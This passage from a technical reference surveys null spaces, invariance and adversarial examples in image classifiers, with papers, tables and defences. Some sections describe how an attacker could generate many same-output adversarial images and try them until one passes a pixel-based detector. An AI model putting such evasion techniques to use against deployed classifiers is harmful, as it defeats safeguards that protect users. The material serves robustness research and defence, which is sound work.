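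In a ReLU network, that distance depends on where units switch on or off. These switching points divide the space of images into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Moving along a null vector v of J therefore leaves the logits exactly unchanged until the path reaches the region's boundary. Crossing it changes J by a matrix bcᵀ, where c is perpendicular to the boundary, so a step v now changes the logits by b(c·v). Since the path crosses the boundary, c·v isn't zero, and the logits change unless the switched unit has no influence on them. To keep the logits constant, the attacker has to change direction at each boundary.

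In networks with smooth activations, the path bends gradually. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (2022) describes the inputs that share an output as a smooth manifold, a curved surface that can have many dimensions. Following null vectors from point to point traces the connected piece that contains the starting input. Other inputs with the same output may lie on separate pieces, which this method never reaches. The companion paper, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), works through a shallow network in which the pieces are curves instead of straight lines.

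None of these directions gives another nearby image with the same output if an ℓ∞ attack has fully converged and every gradient entry is nonzero. Each pixel change is then at the limit that raises the loss, so any small move within the budget lowers it. Inputs with identical logits have identical losses, so no other nearby image within the budget can share the output, though images farther away can. If the attack leaves many pixel changes short of their limits, the Jacobian has far more usable null directions than the first layer of ViT-Base, where Liu's team counted 2 per patch and Ozbulak's team counted 13.

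Computing J takes roughly one backward pass per logit, and the attacker must repeat this for each image. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) restrict J to the classes they want to rank. Their attack combines the right singular vectors of the restricted matrix, which are perpendicular directions in image space, and they test it on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers. A same-output search would factorise the full J in the same way but keep the directions with singular value zero.

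### Following one probability across image space

A much larger set of images shares only the probability of one class. This is a single equation, so the set, called a level set, normally has 150,527 dimensions. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed an algorithm called level-set traversal to move through it. The algorithm starts from a source image, such as a goose, and heads for a target image, such as a dog:

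1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the class "goose" at the current image.
2. Take the difference between the dog and the current image, and remove the part that lies along the gradient.
3. Move a fraction of the way along what remains.
4. Add a small correction that raises the probability of "goose", to make up for curvature.
5. Repeat, but stop if the probability has fallen by more than a set amount.

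The experiment used about 1,000 ImageNet images with five targets each, and the table shows averages. "Robust" networks are those trained to resist attacks of 4/255. Each triangle has the source image and two end images as its corners.

| Network | Largest pixel difference between end image and target | Source-class probability: source image | Along straight lines from source to end image | Over triangles |
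|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Robust DeiT-Small | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the end image differs from the photograph of the dog by at most about 12/255, but the network still labels it a goose. This difference is slightly too large for the image to count as an adversarial example of the dog under the 8/255 budget. The goose probability stays high along the straight line between the two images. It is much lower inside the triangles, so Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the high-probability region to a star with very many arms.

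They explain the straight lines by pointing out that, in a ReLU network, many directions are perpendicular to the gradients of both neighbouring regions. But a direction that is null on both sides of a boundary runs parallel to that boundary, so it can't explain a line that crosses many regions. Saturation may be a better explanation, because when a probability is close to 1, large changes in the logits can have little effect on it.

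For the same reason, a constant probability is weak evidence of a constant output. The logits of the other 999 classes can also change. To build a family of inputs that share an adversarial example's output, an attacker could start the traversal from that example, project each step onto the null space of J and reject steps that take the perturbation over budget.

### Learning a change that a transformer almost ignores

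Jacobian null vectors have to be recomputed for every image. Liu and colleagues looked for a single vector that works for nearly all images. They add it after the patch embedding, at the input of the encoder, which is the stack of attention layers that makes up most of a vision transformer. If u is the encoder input for an image and z(u) the resulting logits, they choose v to minimise

average of ‖z(u + v) − z(u)‖ − λ log ‖v‖

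over the training images. The first term keeps the logits close to their original values. The second stops v from shrinking to zero, and a larger λ produces a longer vector. Ordinary gradient descent from a random starting point is enough.

They trained such vectors for ViT-Small and ViT-Base with 32 × 32 patches, using about 9,500 images from ten ImageNet classes, and tested them on about 4,000 others. The vectors did little harm to the predictions at any length tested. Then they randomly shuffled the entries of each vector, which doesn't change its length. The shuffled vectors damaged the predictions badly, so the original vectors must do little harm because of their direction.

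In tests, these vectors behaved partly like a null space. Shrinking a vector reduced its effect at least in proportion, and mixtures of two vectors stayed within the error limit set for each one. Unlike true null vectors, these can't be scaled up indefinitely.

An attacker would still have to produce v by changing pixels. In this case the equation for later layers is linear, because only the patch embedding comes before the encoder. Both models use a full-rank matrix to reduce the 3,072 values of a patch to fewer numbers, so for any change in those numbers there is a pixel change that produces it, though that pixel change may exceed the norm budget or the pixel range. The attacker can't produce any part of v that falls on the class token, an extra encoder input that doesn't come from the image.

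### How many images must share their logits

Even among images saved with 8-bit pixel values, enormous numbers must share the same output. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a pixel value that isn't close to black or white can take 17 different values. The box around a 224 × 224 colour image therefore holds up to 17^150,528 images, or about 2^615,000, but a network that stores each of its 1,000 logits in 32 bits can return at most 2^32,000 different sets of logits.

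Nearly every image in the box shares its logits with at least 2^500,000 others. If we call a set of logits rare when no more than 2^500,000 images produce it, all the rare sets together account for at most 2^532,000 images, or about one in 2^83,000 of those in the box. This holds for any architecture, with or without a null space.

Adversarial examples could all be among the exceptions, the inputs whose output no other input in the box shares. Random changes of up to 8/255 seldom change the label, so adversarial images probably make up a very small share of the box. For a linear classifier with no zero weights, for example, the most damaging perturbation is the only one in the box that gives its score in exact arithmetic, even if many weaker perturbations share scores.

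Suppose an image keeps its wrong label when any combination of 32,001 of its pixel values, about a fifth of the total, changes by one storage step each. This gives 2^32,001 adversarial images, more than there are possible sets of logits, so at least two of them must have the same logits. An attack with some margin could plausibly meet this condition. But the count doesn't show which images share logits, and the attacker's original adversarial example may not be one of them.

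### Finding collisions when the inputs are discrete

*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between three search problems used in cryptography. Inversion means finding an input that produces a given output. Finding a second preimage means starting with a given input and finding another that produces the same output. Collision finding means finding any two inputs that share an output, and it is the easiest of the three because both inputs can be chosen freely. Someone who already has an adversarial example faces the second-preimage problem, but the new input must also stay within the perturbation budget.

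If inputs can be any real numbers, collisions (different inputs with the same output) are trivial to find by adding a null vector of the weights to an input. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows only inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1. Adding a null vector to such an input almost never gives another valid one. Saved images have a milder version of this problem because their pixel values are stored in fixed steps, and the entries of a trained layer's null vector are rarely all whole multiples of those steps.

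The network has n inputs, one layer of random weights, and m outputs that are each 1 or −1. The difficulty of finding collisions, which are different inputs with the same output, depends on the activation function. Suppose the function is constant above a threshold κ that is small compared with √(n/m). When m/n is low enough, a fast algorithm can build two quite different inputs that push every weighted sum above κ, so both inputs produce the same output.

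The hard case is an activation that jumps between 1 and −1 at random points over a wide range. For this activation, they prove that online algorithms, which fix the entries one after another without using later weights, have an exponentially small chance of finding two colliding inputs that differ in a substantial share of their entries. The proof relies on an overlap gap, meaning that groups of colliding pairs can't all lie at intermediate distances from one another. The team's 2025 paper found such a gap for a regular square-wave activation, though in that paper the binary vector represents a network's weights and the random matrix represents its data. The two search algorithms they tested failed well before the predicted gap appeared.

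Ordinary image classifiers differ greatly from this setting because their activations don't oscillate, their weights aren't random, and an approximate collision is usually enough for an attacker. Still, the hardness results show that a counting argument can guarantee that collisions exist without providing an efficient way to find them.

### Text prompts

Language models also take discrete inputs, and large searches for collisions between their inputs have found none. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) studies the values that a model computes at a prompt's last token and uses to predict the next one. It proves that in standard models with smooth activations, different prompts almost surely produce different values. For any two different prompts, the weights that would make them collide form a set of zero volume. Random initialisation avoids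 this set with probability one, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps doesn't lead into it.

A comparison of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs, found no collisions. Reducing the precision of the weights to 4 bits produced none either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions when the internal values are rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

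These results are compatible with a vision transformer having a null space, because the theorem covers a finite set of prompts, while a null space consists of continuous changes. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer's components can map different real vectors to the same output, and they leave vision transformers as an open problem.

Similar reasoning does apply to the first layer of a vision transformer when the inputs are 8-bit images. Two such images differ by a whole number of steps in every entry. For any nonzero difference n, the weights with Wn = 0 form a set of zero volume, and because there are only finitely many differences, these sets together still have zero volume. With exact arithmetic and weights that have no special structure, even DeiT-Tiny's first layer would therefore give every 8-bit image its own output, although its null space has three quarters of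 the input's dimensions. Adding a null vector rounded to whole steps barely changes the output, and limited numerical precision can make some of these nearly equal outputs identical.

Because precision is limited, some long prompts must also produce identical values at the last token. Llama-3.1-8B computes 4,096 values there and has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At 32 bits per value, there are more possible 7,800-token prompts than possible combinations of values.

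### Many adversarial examples with different outputs

An attacker usually needs only a wrong label, and far more inputs satisfy that condition than share one exact output. In the three-input network, with the input (0.50, 0.45, 0.20) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 as before, about 28% of the box around the input belongs to class B. The inputs with any one score form a flat slice through the box, and that slice has zero volume.

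One way to collect varied attacks is to look for perpendicular perturbations that each cause an error. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) shows how many can exist to first order. Suppose each perturbation must increase the loss by at least a fraction α of the increase from the best perturbation of the same length. If g is the gradient of the loss, its squared components along perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖², so at most 1/α² such perturbations can exist. The paper also proves that this number, rounded down, is attainable unless it exceeds the number of input dimensions.

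On a fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 perpendicular attack directions per image, with Euclidean length up to 5. By their formula, having 44 directions requires each to achieve at most about 15% of the best increase. A length of 5 is also large, about half the average distance between two MNIST images. Random perturbations of that length in the space these directions span fooled the network 99% of the time. For a convolutional network, they found an average of 15 directions.

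Finding many attacks on the same image doesn't depend on a null space. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports more than 50 perpendicular ℓ∞ attack directions for 30% of the test images on Inception v3, whose first layer has no null vectors. Each direction raises the loss by itself, whereas a Jacobian null vector leaves the loss unchanged to first order and is useful only when added to an attack that already works.

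An attacker can also train a second network to produce perturbations. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) describes a generator that turns ten random numbers into a perturbation intended to work on any image, with entries of at most 10/255. One part of its training loss rewards wrong predictions. Another rewards differences between the target network's outputs for different perturbations, whereas a same-output family needs those outputs to match. In tests of 100 generated perturbations on 50,000 images, a perturbation changed the predicted label of 87% of the images on average for ResNet-50 and 78% for VGG-16.

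*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) studies the reverse problem, using one perturbation for many images. Gradient descent found a single perturbation that made ResNet-50 assign each of about 160 images to its own randomly chosen class, though with pixel changes well above 8/255. Fort then estimates how many separate class regions must surround an image to make this possible. If a perturbation moves each image into a random one of C classes, hitting n chosen targets takes about Cⁿ regions. With 1,000 classes and 160 images, that is 10^480. The estimate uses a deliberately simple model and counts regions with a confident label, not inputs with equal logits.

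An attacker could combine Fort's method with the null-space search. First-layer null vectors are the same for every image, so if a perturbation P fools the network on 160 images, adding a null vector n to P leaves the logits for all 160 exactly the same. The attacker needs to check only once that P + n is within the norm budget, but must check the pixel range for each image.

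## Whether more adversarial examples mean less robustness

When a perturbation leaves part of its norm budget unused, one attack on a vision transformer can yield an enormous number of adversarial examples. Ozbulak and colleagues infer that neural networks are less secure than people had assumed, with flaws "far worse than what our intuition tells us". Their argument has two premises:

1. An adversarial example may have countless companions, meaning other inputs within the budget that give the same output.
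2. A network with more adversarial examples is at greater risk.

Even where such companions fit the budget, we need a reason to think their number affects the risk. Calculations without a named source were again done for this reference.

### One failure already counts

If a standard network has one adversarial example, it has infinitely many, even without null-space directions. The network's logits change continuously with the pixel values, so if the wrong class has the highest logit by some margin, it still has the highest logit after any small enough change to the image. Every such adversarial example therefore lies in a small region of others, and part of that region is within the perturbation budget even if the example itself is at the limit. Null-space directions can extend the region much further.

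A claim that there are "more" adversarial examples therefore needs another way of counting. One could count the images that an 8-bit file can store, or measure the share of permitted changes that cause an error. Robust accuracy, the usual yardstick, depends on neither. It is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the corresponding error rate as the average over test images of

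max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [f(x + δ) ≠ y]

where f is the classifier and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. One failure is enough to make the maximum 1, and a billion more leave it at 1. The null-space search starts from an image that already fools the network, so it can only add failures around test images that count as failures anyway. It can't lower robust accuracy at all.

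### A network that ignores the border

Suppose a network classifies pictures of 222 × 222 pixels. A second network accepts pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, discards a border one pixel wide and passes the rest to the first network. The border contains 892 pixels, or 2,676 colour values, and none of them affects the output.

With 8-bit images and a budget of 8/255, each border entry can take up to 17 values. Each adversarial image for the first network therefore corresponds to as many as 17^2,676 (about 10^3,293) adversarial images for the second. But the number of correctly classified images grows by the same factor, so the share of the box that causes errors stays the same. Robust accuracy also stays the same, because an attack on the larger image succeeds exactly when the first network misclassifies the central part.

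Someone who uses the second network is in no more danger than someone who crops the pictures first and then uses the first network.

The claim about companions holds fully in this example. The loss gradient is zero at every border pixel, so even an attack that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget elsewhere leaves the border free. The first layer also has 2,676 more null directions than before. If a larger family of adversarial examples or a higher nullity were enough to make a network less robust, the second network would be less robust than the first.

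Most null directions in a real network change many pixels at once. This can make it harder to calculate the share of the box that causes errors, but the argument about robust accuracy doesn't depend on that share.

### When the number could matter

The best argument for Ozbulak's team is that robustness is worth measuring beyond the worst case. For example, a camera sensor adds random noise, and its user may care more about how often that noise causes errors than about whether some perturbation could. Robey devotes a chapter to probabilistic robustness, which balances average and worst-case performance by requiring a network to be right on most perturbations instead of all of them. The number of variants can also matter when a defence relies on recognising known inputs.

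However, measures of average performance depend on the share of perturbations that cause errors rather than their number. In the border example this share didn't change. Under a Euclidean budget, ignored inputs reduce it. Suppose a network has one input and makes an error when that input rises by more than half the budget ε. Then 25% of the permitted changes cause an error. If we add an input that the network ignores, the permitted changes fill a disc and the share falls to 19.6%. A second ignored input turns the disc into a ball and lowers the share to 15.6%. With 99 ignored inputs, the share is below one in ten million.

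Part of the length of a random change falls on the ignored inputs, where it has no effect. A deliberate attacker changes only the other inputs, so the worst case is the same in every version.

The same effect weakens random noise in a vision transformer. Like rounding error, noise that is equally strong in all directions has only a quarter of its squared length in DeiT-Tiny's row space, so the part that affects the model is half as long as the full noise.

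A network with a large null space doesn't necessarily tolerate noise better, because training may make it more sensitive to directions outside the null space. If DeiT-Tiny's response to those directions were twice as strong, the noise would have the same effect as in a network without a null space, and a deliberate attack along them would have twice the effect. To compare two networks, we need to know how strongly each one responds to the directions it doesn't ignore, which nullity doesn't measure.

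### Nullity as a measure of risk

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest using their survey figures as benchmarks of adversarial risk, on the condition that the figures turn out to correlate with how easy a network is to attack. They consider several figures, including the share of weight matrices that have a null space and the total nullity over all layers. These don't always agree with first-layer nullity, as four of their vision transformers show:

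| Network | Weight matrices with a null space | Total nullity | First-layer nullity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 30% | 7,490 | 576 |
| DeiT-Base | 32% | 27,653 | 1 |
| ViT-Base | 36% | 27,665 | 13 |
| ViT-Large | 47% | 73,780 | 0 |

DeiT-Tiny would be the safest of the four models if judged by total nullity, but the least safe if judged by first-layer nullity, which is the measure that matters for the null-space search.

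The table also complicates their advice to use compact networks and knowledge distillation, in which a small network is trained to imitate a larger one. Compact networks tend to have a lower total because their matrices are smaller. But a compact vision transformer usually has a narrow embedding, which raises the minimum number of directions that have no effect on its first layer's output.

Ozbulak and colleagues' other suggestions have similar problems at the first layer. As noted earlier, neither pruning filters nor spectral normalisation lowers the layer's nullity. Weight decay by itself doesn't either, since it shrinks all weights by the same factor. Combined with training, it can create more near-null directions. They also mention careful weight initialisation, but a random matrix almost surely has the lowest nullity its shape allows. Lowering it further requires changing the shape,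 for instance by using smaller patches or a wider embedding.

A search found no studies that correlate nullity with robust accuracy. The survey's figures for attack-resistant networks don't help, because the shape of the first layer keeps the networks' nullity almost constant. A comparison across architectures would be hard to interpret, since DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Base, for example, differ in capacity as well as nullity. A fairer test would force the first layer of one architecture to have various ranks, train each version the same way and run the same strong attack on all of them.

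### Rank and compressibility

The closest experiments concern effective rank, a measure of how many directions a weight matrix responds to strongly. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that weights that are both sparse and low-rank made small MNIST networks more robust. The first layer of one of these networks turns 784 pixel values into 20 numbers, so its nullity is at least 764 no matter how training changes its effective rank.

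*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) looked at robustness and low-rank weight matrices in experiments on ResNet-18, and concludes that neither implies the other. Late in training, a penalty pushed the weight matrices towards either low or high rank. Under adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, the high-rank version had better robust accuracy than both the low-rank version and a network trained without the penalty.

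The more recent *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) explains how low rank could harm robustness. It examines networks whose weights are easy to compress because a few neurons or a few singular values dominate. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches changes in one direction. Suppose the squares of a layer's singular values add up to 1. If 400 singular values share this total equally, each is 0.05. If only four do, each is 0.5, so the layer amplifies a change along one of those four directions ten times as much.

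Barsbey and colleagues tested this mechanism on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units. They penalised the sum of the singular values while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. As the penalty grew, the network became easier to compress and its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also aligned more closely with the directions that the layer amplified most. In a network with two hidden layers, their theoretical bound correlated with the measured robustness gap at 0.947.

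They found the same trend in ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and it persisted under adversarial training. The trend also appeared in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, when they fine-tuned it to have sparser weights and then tested it on ImageNet.

The harm here comes from the large singular values rather than the zeros. Adding a border that the network ignores to a picture creates thousands of zero singular values but changes neither the other singular values nor the network's robustness. A low-rank network can become fragile if training amplifies the remaining directions to compensate. Nullity could therefore correlate with fragility in some groups of networks without causing it.

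Of the proposed defences, spectral normalisation may improve robustness because it limits the largest singular value, even though it does not change nullity. The case for pruning is weaker. Barsbey's team pruned ResNet-18 networks after adversarial training. The network trained to be compressible kept more of its accuracy at high pruning ratios than the ordinary network did, but its robust accuracy never exceeded that of the unpruned ordinary network. They think the most promising compromise is moderate pruning combined with other methods, such as knowledge distillation. The earlier studies they review report conflicting findings on compression and robustness.

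### Training a network to ignore more

Liu and colleagues take the opposite view to Ozbulak's team. They see insensitivity to certain changes as a source of robustness and try to increase it by fine-tuning vision transformers on noise that the network already almost ignores. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the inputs of the encoder, with entries between −3 and 3.
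2. Adjust the noise by gradient descent until the average change in the output probabilities falls below a tolerance of 0.03.
3. Train the network for 40 steps to classify both the clean and the noisy versions correctly.

Liu and colleagues repeat this for 20 rounds, using about 10% of the ImageNet training images. A full run takes about as much computation as eight ordinary passes through ImageNet, most of it for the noise search. As training proceeds, longer noise vectors fit within the tolerance, which they take as informal evidence that the approximate null space is growing. The method doesn't aim to enlarge the patch embedding's exact null space, which has a minimum size set by the layer's shape.

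The table shows accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which shows an error score (lower is better). C&W is Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack, Patch-Fool attacks selected image patches, and DamageNet is a collection of ready-made adversarial images. ImageNet-C contains photographs with effects such as fog, snow and noise. TRADES is a form of adversarial training also designed to preserve accuracy on clean images.

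| Network and fine-tuning | Clean | FGSM | C&W | Patch-Fool | DamageNet | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, original | 74.19 | 13.79 | 4.63 | 0.68 | 29.82 | 71.13 |
| ViT-Small, null-space noise | 77.47 | 25.95 | 9.37 | 19.10 | 32.43 | 55.98 |
| ViT-Small, random noise | – | 23.18 | – | – | 29.61 | 54.68 |
| ViT-Small, Mądry's adversarial training | 70.53 | 39.37 | – | – | 49.91 | 81.74 |
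| ViT-Small, TRADES | 74.02 | 38.85 | – | – | 36.28 | 73.11 |
| ViT-Base, original | 77.68 | 25.65 | 12.54 | 15.92 | 38.69 | 62.16 |
| ViT-Base, null-space noise | 81.42 | 36.50 | 14.23 | 23.52 | 40.44 | 47.82 |

Fine-tuning on null-space noise improved every score for both networks. It also helped on most of the other unusual image collections tested, such as sketches and artworks. But the gains don't clearly come from a larger null space. Accuracy on clean images rose by more than three points, so part of the improvement under attack may come from a generally better classifier. Fine-tuning ViT-Small on random noice gave about three quarters of the improvement against FGSM and a slightly better ImageNet-C score. Null-space noise had a clearer advantage on other collections, including sketches, where accuracy was 25.67%, compared with 14.77% for random noise.

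Adversarial training did much better than null-space noise against FGSM. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their method gives a better balance across attacks and natural changes. When they applied it to a ViT-Base already trained with a form of adversarial training, FGSM accuracy rose only from 48.80% to 48.98%, and clean accuracy fell slightly.

The attacks were also weak. They ran FGSM with a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the budget in this reference's running example, and the fine-tuned ViT-Small got only about a quarter of the images right. Under the stronger C&W attack, fine-tuning raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 12.54% to 14.23%. They report no test with PGD or AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The results support fine-tuning as a way to make a network handle unusual images better, but are poor evidence of robustness at the usual budgets.

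Hu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *NPAT*, use a null space for a different purpose. They want to avoid the loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training usually causes. They start from an accurate network and compute the null space of its final layer. One version of the method projects the changes in the training samples onto this null space. The other projects the updates to the final layer's weights, so that its outputs on clean images stay close to those of the accurate network.

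Hu and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This suggests that null directions can be useful in training. But they don't vary the size of the null space, so their experiments can't show whether a larger one makes a network more or less robust.

### Large changes that the network ignores

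The null-space search can also add vectors far larger than any norm budget for adversarial examples. The network then gives the same confident prediction for a picture that people can no longer recognise. Ozbulak and colleagues regard this insensitivity as harmful, though they accept that ignoring a mild disturbance can be good.

Whether a large change that the network ignores is a failure depends on what the change does to the picture. Liu and colleagues used null-space noise to add a conference logo to photographs as a visible watermark. The predicted class stayed the same, and the confidence changed by about 0.0001. If people can still see the object behind the logo, the network should ignore the logo.

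Tramèr and colleagues reserve the term "invariance adversarial example" for a stricter case, in which people assign the altered image to a different class but the network's prediction doesn't change. They exclude images that people can't label at all, which would rule out most photographs altered by large, random null-space patterns, because these no longer have a correct class. A classifier that must always pick a class can't label such an image correctly, but high confidence is still misleading.

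In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced the more serious kind, with pictures that clearly show something else. They built a network that can run backwards, so that every complete set of final values corresponds to exactly one input. The classifier uses 1,000 of these values as the ImageNet logits and ignores the rest. They took the logits from one photograph and the ignored values from another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image.

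Each new image looked like the photograph that supplied the ignored values, but all 1,000 of its logits exactly matched those of the other photograph. The network was a reasonable classifier, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 24.7% for ResNet-50. A gradient-based search gave similar results on an ordinary ResNet-152, though the logits matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss. It rewards a network for putting enough information into the logits to predict the training labels. Once a few features predict the labels well, the loss does little to make the network use the others, even if people rely on them. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to predict the class from the values that the original classifier ignores, and train the main network to make those predictions fail. This removes class information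 from the ignored values.

Their analysis also shows how a large ignored change can matter to robust accuracy. Suppose an image looks like a dog but has the logits of a photograph of a goose. It differs from the goose photograph by a large change that the network ignored, and from a nearly identical photograph of a dog by a small change that changed the predicted label. If the small change fits the norm budget and the network classifies the dog photograph correctly, the image is an ordinary adversarial example.

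The level-set traversal by Balasubramanian and colleagues comes close to producing such cases on an ordinary ResNet-50, but its directions depend on all the layers. First-layer null vectors alone are less likely to produce them, because they could connect the goose to the dog only if the two photographs had almost the same row-space part. Training adjusts the first layer to respond to common patterns in photographs, so images of different classes will usually differ in that part.

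### When robust accuracy hides the opposite error

A perturbation within the norm budget can sometimes change an image's true class. A network that keeps its original prediction then counts as robust even though it is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, where budgets are large enough to turn one digit into another. Their automated method looks for a digit of another class that closely matches the original after small rotations and shifts, then moves the original towards it within the budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

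At a budget of 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37% of images and the hand-made changes on 88%. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. The team also tested a network mathematically guaranteed to have at least 87% robust accuracy at 0.4. The network kept the original label for 96% of the automatically altered images, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The guarantee was correct, but it assumed that no permitted change alters the true class.

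Networks with more protection against ordinary attacks did worse on these images. When people accepted an automatic change with a budget of 0.3 as a new digit, an undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never agreed. The sample is small, but *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) also found that norm-robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

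Standard test sets can hide the problem because their images are unusually tidy. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether a digit is an 8, and this clue remains useful after changes of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the excessive invariance, but networks trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one. They also prove that finding a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

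The danger is smaller at the budget of 8/255 used here. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and they suspect that defences aimed at 32/255 are too insensitive. A person should normally see the same object in a photograph and in companions that stay within 8/255 of it.

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error when a network trains on both kinds of example at once. Training on one kind after the other worked less well. The paper used human labels because it found that the earlier automated method often got the new class wrong.

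Other researchers study invariance with model metamers, which are images optimised to produce the same internal values in a model as a reference image. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues on more than a dozen vision models. People could make out some metamers matched to early layers, but those matched to deep layers looked like noise, and people named their class at close to chance level. Adversarial training narrowed the gap between models and people more than any other change, but did not close it.

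Many of these invariances seem to be specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that people recognise an image more easily when it is optimised for several models at once. Changes to the image must then have little effect on every model, which rules out directions to which only one model is invariant.

Adversarial training thus appears to make invariance worse in the MNIST experiments and better in the metamer experiments. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) adds to the metamer evidence, reporting that metamers from a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks remained easy for other models to interpret. But Tramèr's team checked only whether the predicted class stays the same within a norm budget, while a metamer must match all the values at a layer. Adversarial training can make a network keep one label over a wider region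 while making its internal values more sensitive to what people see.

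## Effects on detection, similarity measures, training and transfer to other models

Null-space copies of an adversarial example can't lower robust accuracy, but they could still affect a filter that detects known attacks or a model trained on the copies. The effect depends on whether the detection or training method uses pixels or the network's features. As before, calculations without a named source were done for this reference.

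### Filters that look for known attacks

If a service blocks only uploads that exactly match known adversarial image files, changing a single pixel value is enough to get past it. Every saved copy with a different null vector therefore counts as new.

A filter could instead block near matches. Every member of a same-output family lies within 8/255 of the original photograph, so any two members differ by at most 16/255 in each pixel value. A filter with that tolerance catches the whole family, but it also blocks the harmless original.

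Comparing first-layer outputs avoids this problem. The row-space part of an image x is

r(x) = (I − P)x

where P projects onto the first layer's null space. For any null vector n, r(x + n) = r(x), so the projection maps all copies made with first-layer null vectors to one representative. The first layer also gives r(x) the same output as x, so the projection doesn't change the prediction. In a vision transformer, the filter can project each patch separately.

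In the three-input network, the inputs (0.40, 0.43, 0.26), (0.46, 0.49, 0.20) and (0.52, 0.55, 0.14) were all adversarial examples with a score of −0.03. The projection turns each of them into (0.21, 0.24, 0.45). The original input, (0.50, 0.45, 0.20), becomes (0.25, 0.20, 0.45), so the filter can still distinguish it from the adversarial examples.

In practice, copies match only approximately because they are rounded to 8 bits. For DeiT-Tiny, the rounding error in the row space has a typical length of about 0.22. A full attack at 8/255 has a length of about 12, and even if only a quarter of its squared length lies in the row space, that part has a length of about 6. A filter can therefore allow for rounding and still distinguish the attack from the original photograph.

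This only catches copies of attacks the service has already identified. A PGD run from another random start usually produces a different row-space part, and so does a change that only later layers discard.

### Detectors that look for unknown attacks

Other detectors try to judge whether an unfamiliar image is adversarial. If a detector uses only the first layer's output or later features, it gives every null-space copy the same score, so it catches all of them or none, and the attacker gains nothing by making more.

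A detector that works on pixels can give each copy a different score. Every copy keeps the wrong label, so the attacker can try them one after another until one passes. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 copies passes would be about 63%. Real copies resemble each other, so their results would be correlated and the gain would be smaller. The defender can remove this advantage by running the detector on r(x) instead of x.

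Some detectors use the null space itself. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, introduce one called NuSA, which measures how much of an input's length lies in the row space:

score = ‖r(x)‖ / ‖x‖

They calculate this score for the input to each fully connected layer and add it to the training loss, so that one network learns both to classify and to detect outliers. The published training and test rules seem to conflict, presumably because one of them has the wrong sign. Minimizing the loss lowers the score for familiar classes, but the test procedure rejects inputs whose score is too low.

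Cook and colleagues tested NuSA on features from a WideResNet, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a small classifier on some of the ten classes and used the others as outliers. For five known classes, they averaged the results over all 252 possible choices. NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but did worse than three others, including one based on the distance to the nearest neighbours. NuSA had almost no effect on classification accuracy. The WideResNet had been trained on all ten classes, so the "unknown" classes were not entirely new to the system.

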